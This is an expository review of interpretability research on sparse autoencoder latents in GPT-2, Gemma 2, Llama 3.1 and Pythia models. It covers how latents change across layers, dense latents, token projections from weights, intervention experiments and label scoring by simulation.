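Whether later layers replace more latents seems to depend on the model. Cho and colleagues counted a latent as changed if no decoder direction in the next layer had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with its own. By this much looser standard, 86.8% of latents in GPT-2 small changed between layers 0 and 1, 16% between layers 1 and 2, and 30% to 40% at later steps. In Gemma 2 2B, 82.8% changed at the first step, 51.9% at the second, and fewer than 5% at each later step. The later rise in GPT-2 small broadly matches what Balcells and colleagues found.

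Two other studies of Gemma 2 2B also found more continuity in later layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) traced latents back to the previous residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output. After layer 18, most latents came from the preceding layer and fewer new ones emerged.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, paired latents across layers by their weights and had a language model judge whether the two labels in each pair meant the same thing. In the early layers, almost no pairs had labels with the same meaning. The share of pairs that did rose after layer 10, and from there latents kept similar meanings for about five layers.

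The early mismatch may be due more to the dictionaries than to the model. Balagansky and colleagues mainly attribute it to uneven L0, which ranges from 59 to 141 in the first five layers but only from 68 to 83 in the next twenty. Their method also assigns every latent exactly one partner, even when no good match exists.

If every layer replaced a random 5% of latents, only 36% of the originals would remain after 20 layers. Gemma's labels could therefore change in later layers mainly because new latents replace old ones, even though nearly every latent has a close match one layer below.

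### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided having to match latents between layers by training a single SAE on residual-stream vectors from every layer of a model, treating each vector as a separate training example. Each latent then has the same encoder and decoder directions at every depth, so it needs only one label for all layers.

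Lawson and colleagues expected latents to switch on at a token and stay active in later layers, because the residual stream carries information upward. Instead, a latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, but at a different layer for another token. To measure this, they divided a latent's activation at each layer by its total over all layers:

$$P(L=\ell \mid t,j)=\frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'}h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

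Here $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$. The variance of this distribution measures how widely the activity spreads over layers. If a latent fires only at layer 2 on one token and, equally strongly, only at layer 6 on another, the variance is 0 for each token alone. For both tokens together, the mean layer is 4 and the variance is 4. If the latent had fired equally at both layers on both tokens, the variance would have been 4 for each token and for both together.

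Lawson and colleagues found something much closer to the first pattern. For a single token, a latent's variance was only around 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens. Most of their models came from the Pythia family, but the patterns were similar in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

The latents active on a token largely change from layer to layer, which suggests that new latents replace earlier ones. But a concept can appear at several depths. If each layer has its own dictionary, the concept may need a separate latent at each of those depths. The same label could then appear in many layers, even if the concept is rarely active in more than one of them at a time.

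The "panic" chain, where latents fire on nearly the same tokens in six successive layers, seems to be an exception. It may be one of a minority of stable concepts. Its direction might also change between layers, so that a shared dictionary would need several latents for it. Lawson and colleagues tested this possibility more generally by first translating each layer's vectors into a form closer to the last layer's. Activity on a single token then spread over more layers, but the overall pattern remained.

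The activation rule may contribute too. Their SAE uses TopK, which keeps only the 32 most active latents, so a concept that weakens slightly can drop out. These measurements cover where latents fire, not what they mean. A good test of the shift from words to topics would be to label the shared dictionary and sort the labels by the layer where each latent is most active.

### Early directions that return at the end

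Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained small dictionaries on individual layers of Pythia-12B, a 36-layer model, and applied each one to vectors from all the layers. The dictionaries from layers 0 and 2 were highly active near the input, less active in the middle layers, and somewhat more active again toward the end, especially at the last layer. Those from layers 10 and 15 were active mostly near the layers they were trained on.

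Latents with labels related to academic subjects behaved similarly. Those for history and business became inactive after the third block and their activity rose sharply again at the last one, while those for philosophy stayed weakly active until about block 11. If early directions do return near the output, the move away from words is not steady across layers. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the first and last layers both capture details of specific tokens, which fits evidence from model weights that token-level meaning is prominent at both ends of the model.

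However, the design is crude for tracing individual concepts. It uses only the vector at the final token of each multiple-choice question. Each dictionary has just 512 latents for a vector of 5,120 numbers, and only one latent can be active at a time, so a latent is inactive whenever another scores higher. If the vectors in the middle layers differ greatly from those an early dictionary was built to reconstruct, a few latents could score highest on nearly every question while the rest seem to disappear.

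The vectors form three separate blocks by similarity: layers 1 to 3, layers 4 to 35, and layer 36. The fading could therefore reflect a general change in the vectors rather than the loss of particular concepts. The percentages also don't show whether a returning latent fires on the same questions as before. Finding out whether its meaning also returns would require labeling it again from its activations at the last layer.

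## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Most latents fire on a tiny fraction of tokens, but dictionaries contain a few that fire on at least a tenth of them. These dense latents rarely get good labels. They are still useful for studying how latents change across layers, because researchers can classify many of them with direct tests on text and weights, without an explainer.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They used the 16k Gemma Scope dictionaries for the residual stream at every layer. For some experiments, they trained new TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small.

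### How many there are at each layer

Sun and colleagues plot the share of latents that fire on more than 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of tokens. All four shares barely change from layer 5 to layer 23, then rise in the last two layers. In layers 0 to 4, the shares above 5% and 10% jump at some layers, but those above 20% and 30% do not. Sun and colleagues attribute the early jumps to variation in how the dictionaries trained, not to differences between the layers.

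They print no table of counts, but the count for layer 25, the last layer, can be calculated from their other figures. One class contains 21 dense latents and makes up 20% of the layer's dense latents, so the layer has about 105 in total, or 0.6% of its 16,384 latents. Boggust and colleagues labelled 1,000 latents per layer, and a random sample of that size would include about six dense ones. Dense latents can therefore have had little influence on the shift in label types that Boggust and colleagues found.

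Dense latents make up a larger share of the latents active on an average token than of the dictionary. If 105 latents each fire on at least 10% of tokens, an average of at least 10.5 of them are active per token. Neuronpedia lists an L0 (the average number of active latents per token) of 116 for this dictionary, so less than 1% of the latents account for at least 9% of those active on an average token.

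### Six classes of dense latent

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues give each latent $i$ an antipodality score, where $e$ stands for an encoder direction and $d$ for a decoder direction:

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,\cos(e_i,e_j)\cdot\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

If a latent's cosines with its closest opposite are −0.95 and −0.96, its score is their product, 0.91. Most dense latents score above 0.9. Two near-copies would also score high, but Sun and colleagues found no such pairs.

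The table gives the test for each class and the depths where the class appears.

| Class | Test | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with distance from a text boundary | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10; position in the whole text at all depths |
| Meaningful-word | Part of speech predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 | Early layers |
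| Context-binding | Over 75% of changes under steering go the right way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Over 20% of the encoder direction lies where the unembedding has least effect | Last few layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens start with the same character | Dense only at layer 25 |
| Principal-component | Cosine above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | No specific range |

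To study position latents, Sun and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They projected each residual-stream vector onto a latent's decoder direction and correlated the result with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text. At layer 5, latent 4341 tracks the beginnings of sentences and latent 8680 tracks the beginnings of paragraphs. Adding newlines purely as formatting did not change what latent 8680 tracks, so it seems to follow real paragraph breaks. A model needs such information at every token. For instance, the length of the sentence so far helps predict a full stop.

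Meaningful-word latents separate nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from all other words. The test used 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, which tags each word's part of speech. The AUC, a measure of how well one variable predicts another, was around 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. It equals balanced accuracy here because both variables are yes-or-no. At layer 2, latent 15089 fires on words that carry much of the meaning, while its opposite, 13092, fires on proper nouns and on function words such as "the" and "in". Meaningful-word latents largely account for the jumps in layers 0 to 4.

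Context-binding latents fire on long runs of tokens, and what those runs have in common depends on the document. In one text, latent 7541 at layer 12 fires on facts about a casino, and its opposite, latent 2009, fires on the search for a buyer. In another text, latent 7541 fires on healthcare and latent 2009 on a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested whether such pairs affect the model's output. They collected the phrases on which each latent fired in a document and had the model continue the text, first normally and then with its vector pushed toward one latent or the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled. For several pairs, most changes in its judgment matched the direction of the push. For the casino pair, it rated 4% of cases unclear when the phrases came from the same document and 71% when they came from other documents.

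The result fits the idea that these latents mark the current topic, whatever it is. However, a judge would struggle to match a continuation about casinos to phrases about healthcare even if the latent had one abstract meaning in both documents, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Nullspace latents lie largely along directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. At layer 25, only about 0.4% of latents are classified as nullspace latents, but three quarters of those are dense, and they make up 40% of the layer's dense latents. Nullspace latents have little direct effect on which token the model predicts next, but some affect how certain the prediction is.

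This is possible because the model rescales its final vector to a standard size before the unembedding. A large component in an ignored direction therefore shrinks the other components, which also shrinks the differences between logits. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits of 4 and 2. Their probabilities are 88% and 12%. If the rescaling halves both logits, the probabilities become 73% and 27%, so the same token is still the more likely one, but by a smaller margin.

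Sun and colleagues found that the combined activation of latents 13748 and 14325, an opposite pair at layer 25, correlates strongly with the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. Removing the pair lowered the entropy, but by much less when they held the rescaling fixed. Other nullspace latents had negligible effects on entropy, so their purpose remains unclear.

Projecting the decoder directions of alphabet latents onto the vocabulary shows that these latents promote or suppress tokens that start with a given letter. Latent 15287 at layer 25 fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its 100 most affected tokens start with R. The letter is that of the next token, not the current one. Layer 25 has 114 alphabet latents, but only 21 are dense. Many of the others are more specific. For example, a latent for tokens that start with "br" fires on 0.6% of tokens.

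The principal-component class is the least informative. Sun and colleagues consistently found one pair of opposite latents along the first principal component, the direction in which the vectors vary most, and this pair has no obvious meaning. The other dense latents aligned little with the top few components, although the researchers had expected many of them to simply reconstruct those directions.

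From early to late layers, dense latents go from tracking position and word type to tracking topics, and finally to controlling the output. The subspace they span also changes. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between these subspaces for every pair of layers, using latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one subspace and layers 10 to 22 largely share another, while the last few layers differ sharply from both.

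The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents, so the trend describes only those that Sun and colleagues had a test for, and the rest might not follow it. The angle measurements are better evidence that something changes with depth, because they include every latent above the threshold, but they do not show what changes.

### Why standard labels fail on them

The passages that activate a position latent may share no word or topic that an explainer could name. If the latent tracks position in the whole text, a 32-token excerpt also leaves out the information the explainer needs, which is where the excerpt occurs in that text.

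The label given to a context-binding latent depends on whether the example passages come from one document or several. Sun and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label latent 7541 repeatedly, from five passages each time. When all five came from the same document, the labels included the band Greta Van Fleet, the *Beautiful Creatures* books and the effects of trauma on children. When they came from different documents, the labels were vaguer, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". Standard labelling mixes documents, so it would tend to produce vague labels. Anyone sorting labels by abstraction could then mistake this vagueness for a high-level concept, mostly in the middle layers, where these latents occur.

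Adding promoted tokens to the prompt helps with "say" latents but not with nullspace latents. Nullspace latents typically promote tokens that the model rarely saw in training, and these tokens don't form a recognisable group.

Latent 14186 at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a public example on Neuronpedia, fires on 35% of tokens. GPT-4o mini labelled it "references to legal or structured standards and their implications". Eight other explainers, using the same method, described it as marking the beginning of a text, a sentence or a sequence, and several of them mentioned the special token that opens every text. But Neuronpedia's sample consists of 128-token passages, so opening tokens make up less than 1% of it. These eight labels probably describe where the latent fires most strongly and leave out nearly all the other places where it fires.

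The latent's effects on the output logits are just as unhelpful. Even the top ten tokens in its promoted list have negative values, from −0.15 to −0.21, while the most suppressed reach −0.80. Only the differences between these values matter, because lowering every logit by the same amount would leave the prediction unchanged. Sun and colleagues do not discuss this latent, and Neuronpedia shows no score for any of its nine labels.

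Dense latents are also awkward to score by detection, because few passages contain no activations. If a latent fired independently on each token with probability 35%, the chance of no activations in a 32-token passage would be $0.65^{32}$, or about one in a million. Real activations cluster, so passages without any are more common than that, but they are unlikely to be typical text.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how label quality varies with firing frequency in dictionaries for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. A scorer estimated a latent's strongest activation in each passage, and the label's score was the rank correlation between these estimates and the real values. Scores fell as firing frequency rose, at every sparsity level they tried. They recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires, because a few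 low-scoring dense latents barely change a plain average. If the 105 dense latents at layer 25 scored 0.5 and all others scored 0.8, the plain average would be 0.798 and the weighted average would be at most 0.773. Since the last two layers have more dense latents, the choice of average could affect comparisons between layers.

### Are dense latents artefacts of training?

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that the two densest latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 small were the same in every dictionary they examined. One fired more as a text went on, and the other fired less. But they also found pairs of opposite latents in which the less dense one seemed uninterpretable. They conjectured that these pairs were "symptoms of optimization failure", with one latent cancelling spurious activations of the other.

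Smith and colleagues point to the training penalty, which depends only on the average number of active latents. A single latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand, so there is no extra penalty for a dense latent that improves the reconstruction. They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency, which nearly eliminated dense latents but made the reconstruction slightly worse.

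The penalty's success does not show that dense latents are artefacts, because the penalty could also stop a dictionary from representing something real. In a discussion of this part of the DeepMind work, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objected that dense latents might span subspaces that are active on most tokens. If so, splitting them up would improve the scores but give a worse description of the model. One of the researchers replied that this was "pretty plausible".

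Sun and colleagues tested the artefact view more directly at layer 25. They trained a dictionary, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's vectors, and trained a new dictionary on what remained. The new dictionary had virtually no dense latents, but dense latents did appear when they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. The results were the same at dictionary widths of about 16,000 and 33,000. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

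This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the model's vectors, but weaker evidence about individual latents. The control removed the same number of latents, but not necessarily the same amount of the vectors' variance. The experiment also covers only the last layer, where nullspace and alphabet latents are common, so it doesn't show whether the early meaningful-word latents are equally robust.

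An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that the dense latents of dictionaries trained from different random initializations spanned much the same subspace, but the individual latents differed. A label for one dense latent may therefore have no counterpart in another dictionary for the same layer. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts.

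Such mixing could arise when a dictionary's L0 is too low. In simulations where the true concepts were known, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that these dictionaries blended concepts that tend to occur together, which especially damaged the latents for frequent concepts.

A simpler explanation for the opposite pairs is that latent activations can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes allowing negative activations for this reason. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives dense opposite pairs from the training objective, using a simplified model in which the data vary along one line. On this account, the signal can be real even though the method splits it into two latents, and the two labels would describe opposite ends of one scale.

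Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) offers some independent support. It reports plausible meanings for six of the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts MLP outputs at several layers. Researchers there had often assumed that dense latents were noise. One early-layer latent fires on content words, much like the meaningful-word latents in Gemma. The dense latents did not form opposite pairs, which fits the view that pairing depends on the kind of dictionary.

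## What the weights show about input and output tokens at each layer

Sun and colleagues identified the alphabet latents from weights alone, by calculating which tokens they promote or suppress. A similar calculation on the encoder side lists the tokens that a latent responds to. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) ran both at every layer of three models. Neither calculation needs text or an explainer, so the results are an independent check on which layers have latents tied to particular words.

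### Two projections

Let $e_i$ and $d_i$ be the encoder and decoder directions of latent $i$, $W_E$ the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The two projections are

$$l_E^i = W_E\,e_i$$

$$l_U^i = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{FinalNorm}(d_i)$$

The input projection $l_E^i$ and the output projection $l_U^i$ each have one number per vocabulary entry. The input projection is high for tokens whose embeddings make the latent more likely to fire, and the output projection is high for tokens the latent promotes. FinalNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before the unembedding.

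The output projection is most reliable in late layers because it leaves out the effect of the layers that follow. The input projection uses only bare token embeddings, so it is most reliable in early layers, before attention has brought in much information from earlier words.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four words and vectors of two numbers, and a latent's encoder and decoder directions are both (0.9, 0.1). The table omits the rescaling because it would not change the order of the tokens in this example.

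| Token | Embedding | Unembedding | Input projection | Output projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Court | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| fish | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| chips | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The latent responds most to "Supreme" and promotes "Court", even though its two directions are identical. It can do this because each word has one vector as an input and a different one as an output.

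Gemma 2 has tied embeddings: it uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output logits. If the toy model did too, the latent would both respond to and promote "Supreme". To promote "Court", it would need a different decoder direction, such as (0.1, 0.9), which has a cosine of only 0.22 with the encoder direction. In Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, the average cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions is about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. Llama 3.1 8B has separate input and output matrices, and the cosines in Llama Scope are much lower at every depth.

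### A test for coherent token lists

Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if the tokens at the top of its list belong together. They use three measures:

- Levenshtein similarity compares the spelling of the top ten tokens. For each pair, it is 1 minus the number of single-character edits that turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer token.
- Cosine similarity compares the embeddings of the same ten tokens.
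- Entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread over the top 100 tokens. It is 0 if one token has all the weight and 4.605, the natural logarithm of 100, if all have the same.

A latent has to pass all three. For the output projection, each threshold is the median value at a layer about two thirds of the way up (layer 16 in Gemma 2 2B, 27 in Gemma 2 9B and 20 in Llama). For the input projection, the thresholds come from layers 3, 6 and 3, respectively. Liu and Deng apply the same thresholds at all the other layers.

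Among the latents that pass at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, one promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "frozen" and similar words, and another promotes "your" in several languages. A third promotes "Ex", "exh" and "EXC", which share letters but almost no meaning.

The share of latents that pass depends heavily on the thresholds. With median thresholds, an average of 25.6% pass per layer in Gemma 2 9B under the output projection. This rises to 50.5% with thresholds at the 25th percentile and falls to 10.0% with thresholds at the 75th. The ranking of layers by pass rate hardly changes over this range under the output projection, with rank correlations of at least 0.95 in all three models. Under the input projection, the lowest correlation is 0.72. The pass rates are therefore useful for comparing layers, but not for estimating how many latents have a meaning.

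Entropy is a weak test on the input side. The thresholds there are between 4.598 and 4.605, so a latent can pass even if its weight is spread almost evenly over 100 tokens. Scaling up all of a latent's scores by the same factor also lowers its entropy, and the input projection does not rescale the encoder direction. So a latent could pass because its encoder vector is long, without having a clearer set of tokens.

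### A U-shape in Gemma and two slopes in Llama

Liu and Deng analysed one residual-stream dictionary for each of the 100 layers in the three models. The Gemma 2 9B dictionaries have 16,384 latents each, and the Llama dictionaries have 32,768.

In both Gemma models, the pass rate under the output projection is high in the first layers, falls in the middle layers and rises again toward the end. The pass rate under the input projection follows a similar U shape, averaging 24.7% for the 2B model and 25.2% for the 9B model.

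In Llama, the pass rate under the input projection is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The pass rate under the output projection starts near zero and rises to over 50% at the last layer. The two rates cross at layer 11, where both are below 1%.

Llama's curves suggest an explanation for the early-layer end of Gemma's U-shaped curve. Early Gemma latents pass the output projection, but their main role may not be to predict words. Because Gemma's embeddings are tied, a latent that detects a word and writes in roughly the direction it reads from will also appear to promote that word. In Llama, where the input and output projections can differ more freely, early latents are linked to words only on the input side. Both models' results are consistent with latents recognising words near the input and predicting them near the output.

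Liu and Deng attribute the difference between the models to tied embeddings. This is plausible, but the dictionaries' training method could also explain it, because both tied models have Gemma Scope dictionaries and the untied one has Llama Scope dictionaries, which were trained differently. Training dictionaries the same way on a tied and an untied model would separate the two explanations.

### Attention-related latents in the middle layers

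Some latents may matter less for the words they promote than for where the model looks next. In each attention head, a position has a query vector, which the head compares with the key vectors of that position and earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more information flows from its position. Liu and Deng convert the decoder direction of each latent into a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$ for every head in the next layer, and compute a score for each pair of latents:

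$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

where $d_{head}$ is the length of the two vectors. In Gemma, the average score is negative in the early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle, the reverse of the U. In Llama, it is negative at almost every layer, but its size also peaks in the middle.

Liu and Deng explain that the negative sign in Llama is harmless because attention depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same attention as scores of 11, 12 and 13. But this also makes the average a poor measure of attention activity in either model, since a layer could have a high average without directing attention to any particular token.

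Another of their measures avoids this problem by converting the scores into shares of attention. A latent counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, it would give more than 95% of its attention to ten or fewer other latents. By this measure, 54% of latents in Gemma 2 9B are specialists, compared with 10% in Llama. In Gemma, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers instead of peaking in the middle. This pattern matches the model's alternation between attention to nearby text and attention to the full text.

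In both models, removing query specialists changed attention far more than removing other latents did. In Gemma 2 9B, the effect was largest at layer 5, the earliest layer tested. There is good evidence that many latents direct attention, but the evidence for a peak in the middle layers is weak.

### A blinded judge and an intervention

Liu and Deng checked the coherence test against judgments from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. For each projection in each model, they took 1,000 latents that passed all three measures and 1,000 that failed all three from each of eight layers. They gave Llama only each latent's top five tokens, without indicating whether the latent had passed, and had it classify whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning.

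For the output projection in Gemma 2 2B, the judge agreed with the test in 91.2% of cases. Guessing would give 50%, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.912 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.82. Kappa averaged 0.83 over all models and projections. The judge's acceptance rate for lists that had passed the test was lowest for Llama's input lists, at 80%.

These figures exclude latents that passed one or two measures, so they cover the easy cases. The judge also did not see the text on which a latent fires. Its agreement shows that the measures detect related tokens, but not that those tokens would make a good label.

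For the other check, Liu and Deng intervened on 100 passing latents per layer, at eight layers each of Gemma 2 9B and Llama. They ran the model on the text that activated each latent most, up to the token where it peaked, then set the latent to zero and measured the change in the logit of the token it promoted most. For comparison, they did the same with a latent from the same layer that failed all three measures, fired on the same token and had a decoder vector of similar length.

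Removing a passing latent changed the logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing its partner changed it by at most 0.13. The passing latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. This is good evidence that the output projection identifies tokens whose logits depend on the latent.

The size of the gap is less informative. Setting a latent to zero removes its decoder vector multiplied by its activation, but Liu and Deng matched only the decoder vectors. They tested each passing latent where its activation peaked, while its partner happened to be active there. If the passing latent's activation were 40 and its partner's were 4, the experiment would remove ten times as much for the passing latent. Liu and Deng also measured both effects on the passing latent's token, and there was no particular reason to expect the partner to promote that token.

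As Liu and Deng acknowledge, this experiment cannot test the input projection, because removing what a latent writes does not show what makes it fire. They tested Llama only from layer 16 upward, so their evidence for the early half of the Llama pattern comes only from the weights and the judge.

### Removing latents for single tokens

Cho and colleagues matched activations in a study of latents that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". They analysed 3.9 million latents from six models. In GPT-2 small, they used activations to find 364 such latents, 91% of them in layer 0. The Neuronpedia label contained the latent's top token for 64% of these 364 latents, compared with 8% of other latents.

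This supports the expectation that early labels name words, but these latents make up only about 1.3% of layer 0. Without the rule's strict requirement that the token begin a new word, the total would rise from 364 to 4,227.

For their removal experiments, Cho and colleagues selected latents by weights instead. They compared each decoder direction with every token's embedding, measured the closest token's lead over the runner-up, and chose latents whose lead was in the top 1% of their layer. They describe single-token latents as concentrated in layer 0 of GPT-2 small but spread over many layers in Gemma. However, their Gemma counts come from this second rule, which selects at most about 1% of each layer and so tends to make the counts look even.

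Researchers removed each latent wherever it fired in 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and measured the change in the logit of its token. As controls, they removed random latents from the same dictionary whose average activation was within a factor of two of the original latent's. Across seven combinations of model and dictionary, removing the original latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls did at 178 of 208 layers.

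With Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the mean drop rose from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last quarter. In Llama, the largest drop was 1.83, at layer 1. The table compares these results with those of the other intervention.

| Model and layer | Median change in Liu and Deng | Mean drop in Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.01 |
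| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | 3.74 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.11 |

The sizes are not comparable, because Liu and Deng measured each latent only at its peak. But in Llama the trends also run in opposite directions, probably because Cho and colleagues chose latents by their similarity to input embeddings, while Liu and Deng used the unembedding. These are separate matrices in Llama, and latents that resemble an input embedding become rare in later layers. Cho and colleagues found 328 at layer 1, 13 at layer 30 and one at layer 31. The disagreement is consistent with the split that Liu and Deng found.

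In Gemma, the selection rule does not distinguish latents that detect a word from latents that predict it. For example, it selected a layer 22 latent for the token "al" that Neuronpedia labels "the word et". This latent probably fires on "et" and predicts the "al" of "et al." If a larger share of the selected latents predict words in later layers, that partly explains why the effect on the logit grows.

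Cho and colleagues also found that removing early latents disrupted later layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as removing late ones. They interpret this as a difference in role. Some of the gap may arise simply because a latent in the first quarter of a 26-layer model has about eight times as many layers above it as one in the last quarter.

### Differences between families of dictionaries

Latents for the same token can differ greatly in importance between two dictionaries for the same layer. Cho and colleagues compared Gemma Scope with dictionaries that use BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens rather than for each token. Removing the "al" latent at layer 22 lowered the logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. Across 627 pairs of latents matched by token, removing the BatchTopK latent generally disrupted later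 layers more.

The labels can differ too. At layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, both dictionaries have a latent for "operatorname", a command for typesetting mathematics. Neuronpedia labels one with a category, "mathematical operators and functions", and the other with the exact word, "the string operatorname".

Cho and colleagues removed a latent, applied the unembedding directly to the vector at that layer, and checked how far the latent's token fell in the ranking. The token stayed within twice its previous rank for 96% to 98% of Llama Scope latents, compared with 62% to 71% of Gemma Scope latents on the Gemma 2 models. They conclude that Llama Scope latents are locally redundant, meaning that other latents make up for the missing one.

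But Cho and colleagues tested Llama Scope only on Llama models, so the difference might come from the model. With untied embeddings, the unembedding may not pick up an early latent's token, in which case removing the latent would barely change the ranking. The final logits are also hard to reconcile with redundancy, since the median drop there was 0.37 in Llama 3.1 8B and less than 0.01 in both Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope.

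Their claim that single-token latents are 46 times as common in Gemma 2 9B as in Llama also depends on the selection rule. That figure comes from a rule based on activations, which a conversion of the Llama Scope dictionaries had altered. Under the rule based on weights, the shares are 0.55% in Gemma and 0.27% in Llama, so single-token latents are only about twice as common in Gemma.

### Input scores and output scores

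*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compares the tokens a latent promotes most with how the latent behaves when the model runs. The input score measures how well those tokens match the latent's activations, and the output score measures how well they match its effect on generated text. In Gemma 2, latents with high output scores were much better for steering, which means changing the model's output by altering a latent. Latents with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the intended concept.

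These scores could help distinguish the two arms of Gemma's U. Suppose an early latent fires on "Court" and, because of tied embeddings, also appears to promote "Court". It would have a high input score, but its output score would be high only if steering with it made the model write about courts.

The input score would work less well for early layers of Llama because it takes its tokens from the decoder side, where early Llama latents rarely have a coherent list. A latent that fires on a single word could score low because its promoted tokens are unrelated to that word. A study using these scores to compare depths in an untied model would also need the input projection.

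### Meanings that the projections miss

The test only checks whether a latent has a direct link to a small set of related tokens, and a latent can fail it in several ways and still have a clear meaning. The U-shaped pattern therefore doesn't show that latents in the middle layers are less meaningful.

The context-binding latents in Gemma's middle layers may have meanings that depend on context. No single token's embedding identifies the current topic, and a latent that marks the topic promotes no fixed set of words.

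The spelling measure also scores forms of one word higher than members of a category. "Run", "runs" and "running" have an average Levenshtein similarity of 0.54, while "red", "blue", "green" and "yellow" average 0.16, which is below the output threshold of 0.19 for Gemma 2 9B. Yet the judge's instructions list these colours as an example of a coherent meaning. If latents in middle layers represent categories more often, as the labels that Boggust and colleagues collected suggest, this bias alone would lower the pass rate in those layers.

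A wider dictionary may also divide one role among several latents. Liu and Deng suggest this may be why fewer Llama latents pass their attention tests, since each would have only part of the effect. They also note that a latent may affect attention several layers later, while their calculation covers only the next layer.

Early Llama latents can affect the output through later layers. Almost none pass the output projection, but when Cho and colleagues removed single-token latents at layer 1, the logits of those tokens fell by 1.83 on average. Some of this effect is not specific to single-token latents, because removing the other latents most similar to the same embeddings lowered the logits by about 1.3. The removed latents are also only 1% of the layer, so some could be among the few that pass. If most do not pass, their effect on the output must come largely through later layers.

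## Simulation scores by layer, from neurons to dictionaries

A model's weights can link a latent to particular words, but researchers have to score an explainer's label to find out whether it is accurate. The oldest results by layer use simulation, which scores a label token by token. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to single neurons, whose scores fell with depth. Later that year, other researchers applied it to SAE latents, whose advantage over simpler units shrank toward the output. Both results suggest that later layers are harder to label, but simulation scores can also fall when labels are no less accurate.

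### Neurons in GPT-2 XL

GPT-4 wrote a label for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, and also scored the labels. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, describe the scores as quite low, and lower still for neurons in deeper layers. OpenAI's announcement of the work reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, roughly one in 300, had labels scoring at least 0.8, and describes most of these neurons as "not very interesting".

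The method also worked poorly for larger models, and OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain. But larger models also differ in ways other than depth, such as having more neurons in each layer, so their low scores are not separate evidence that depth is the cause.

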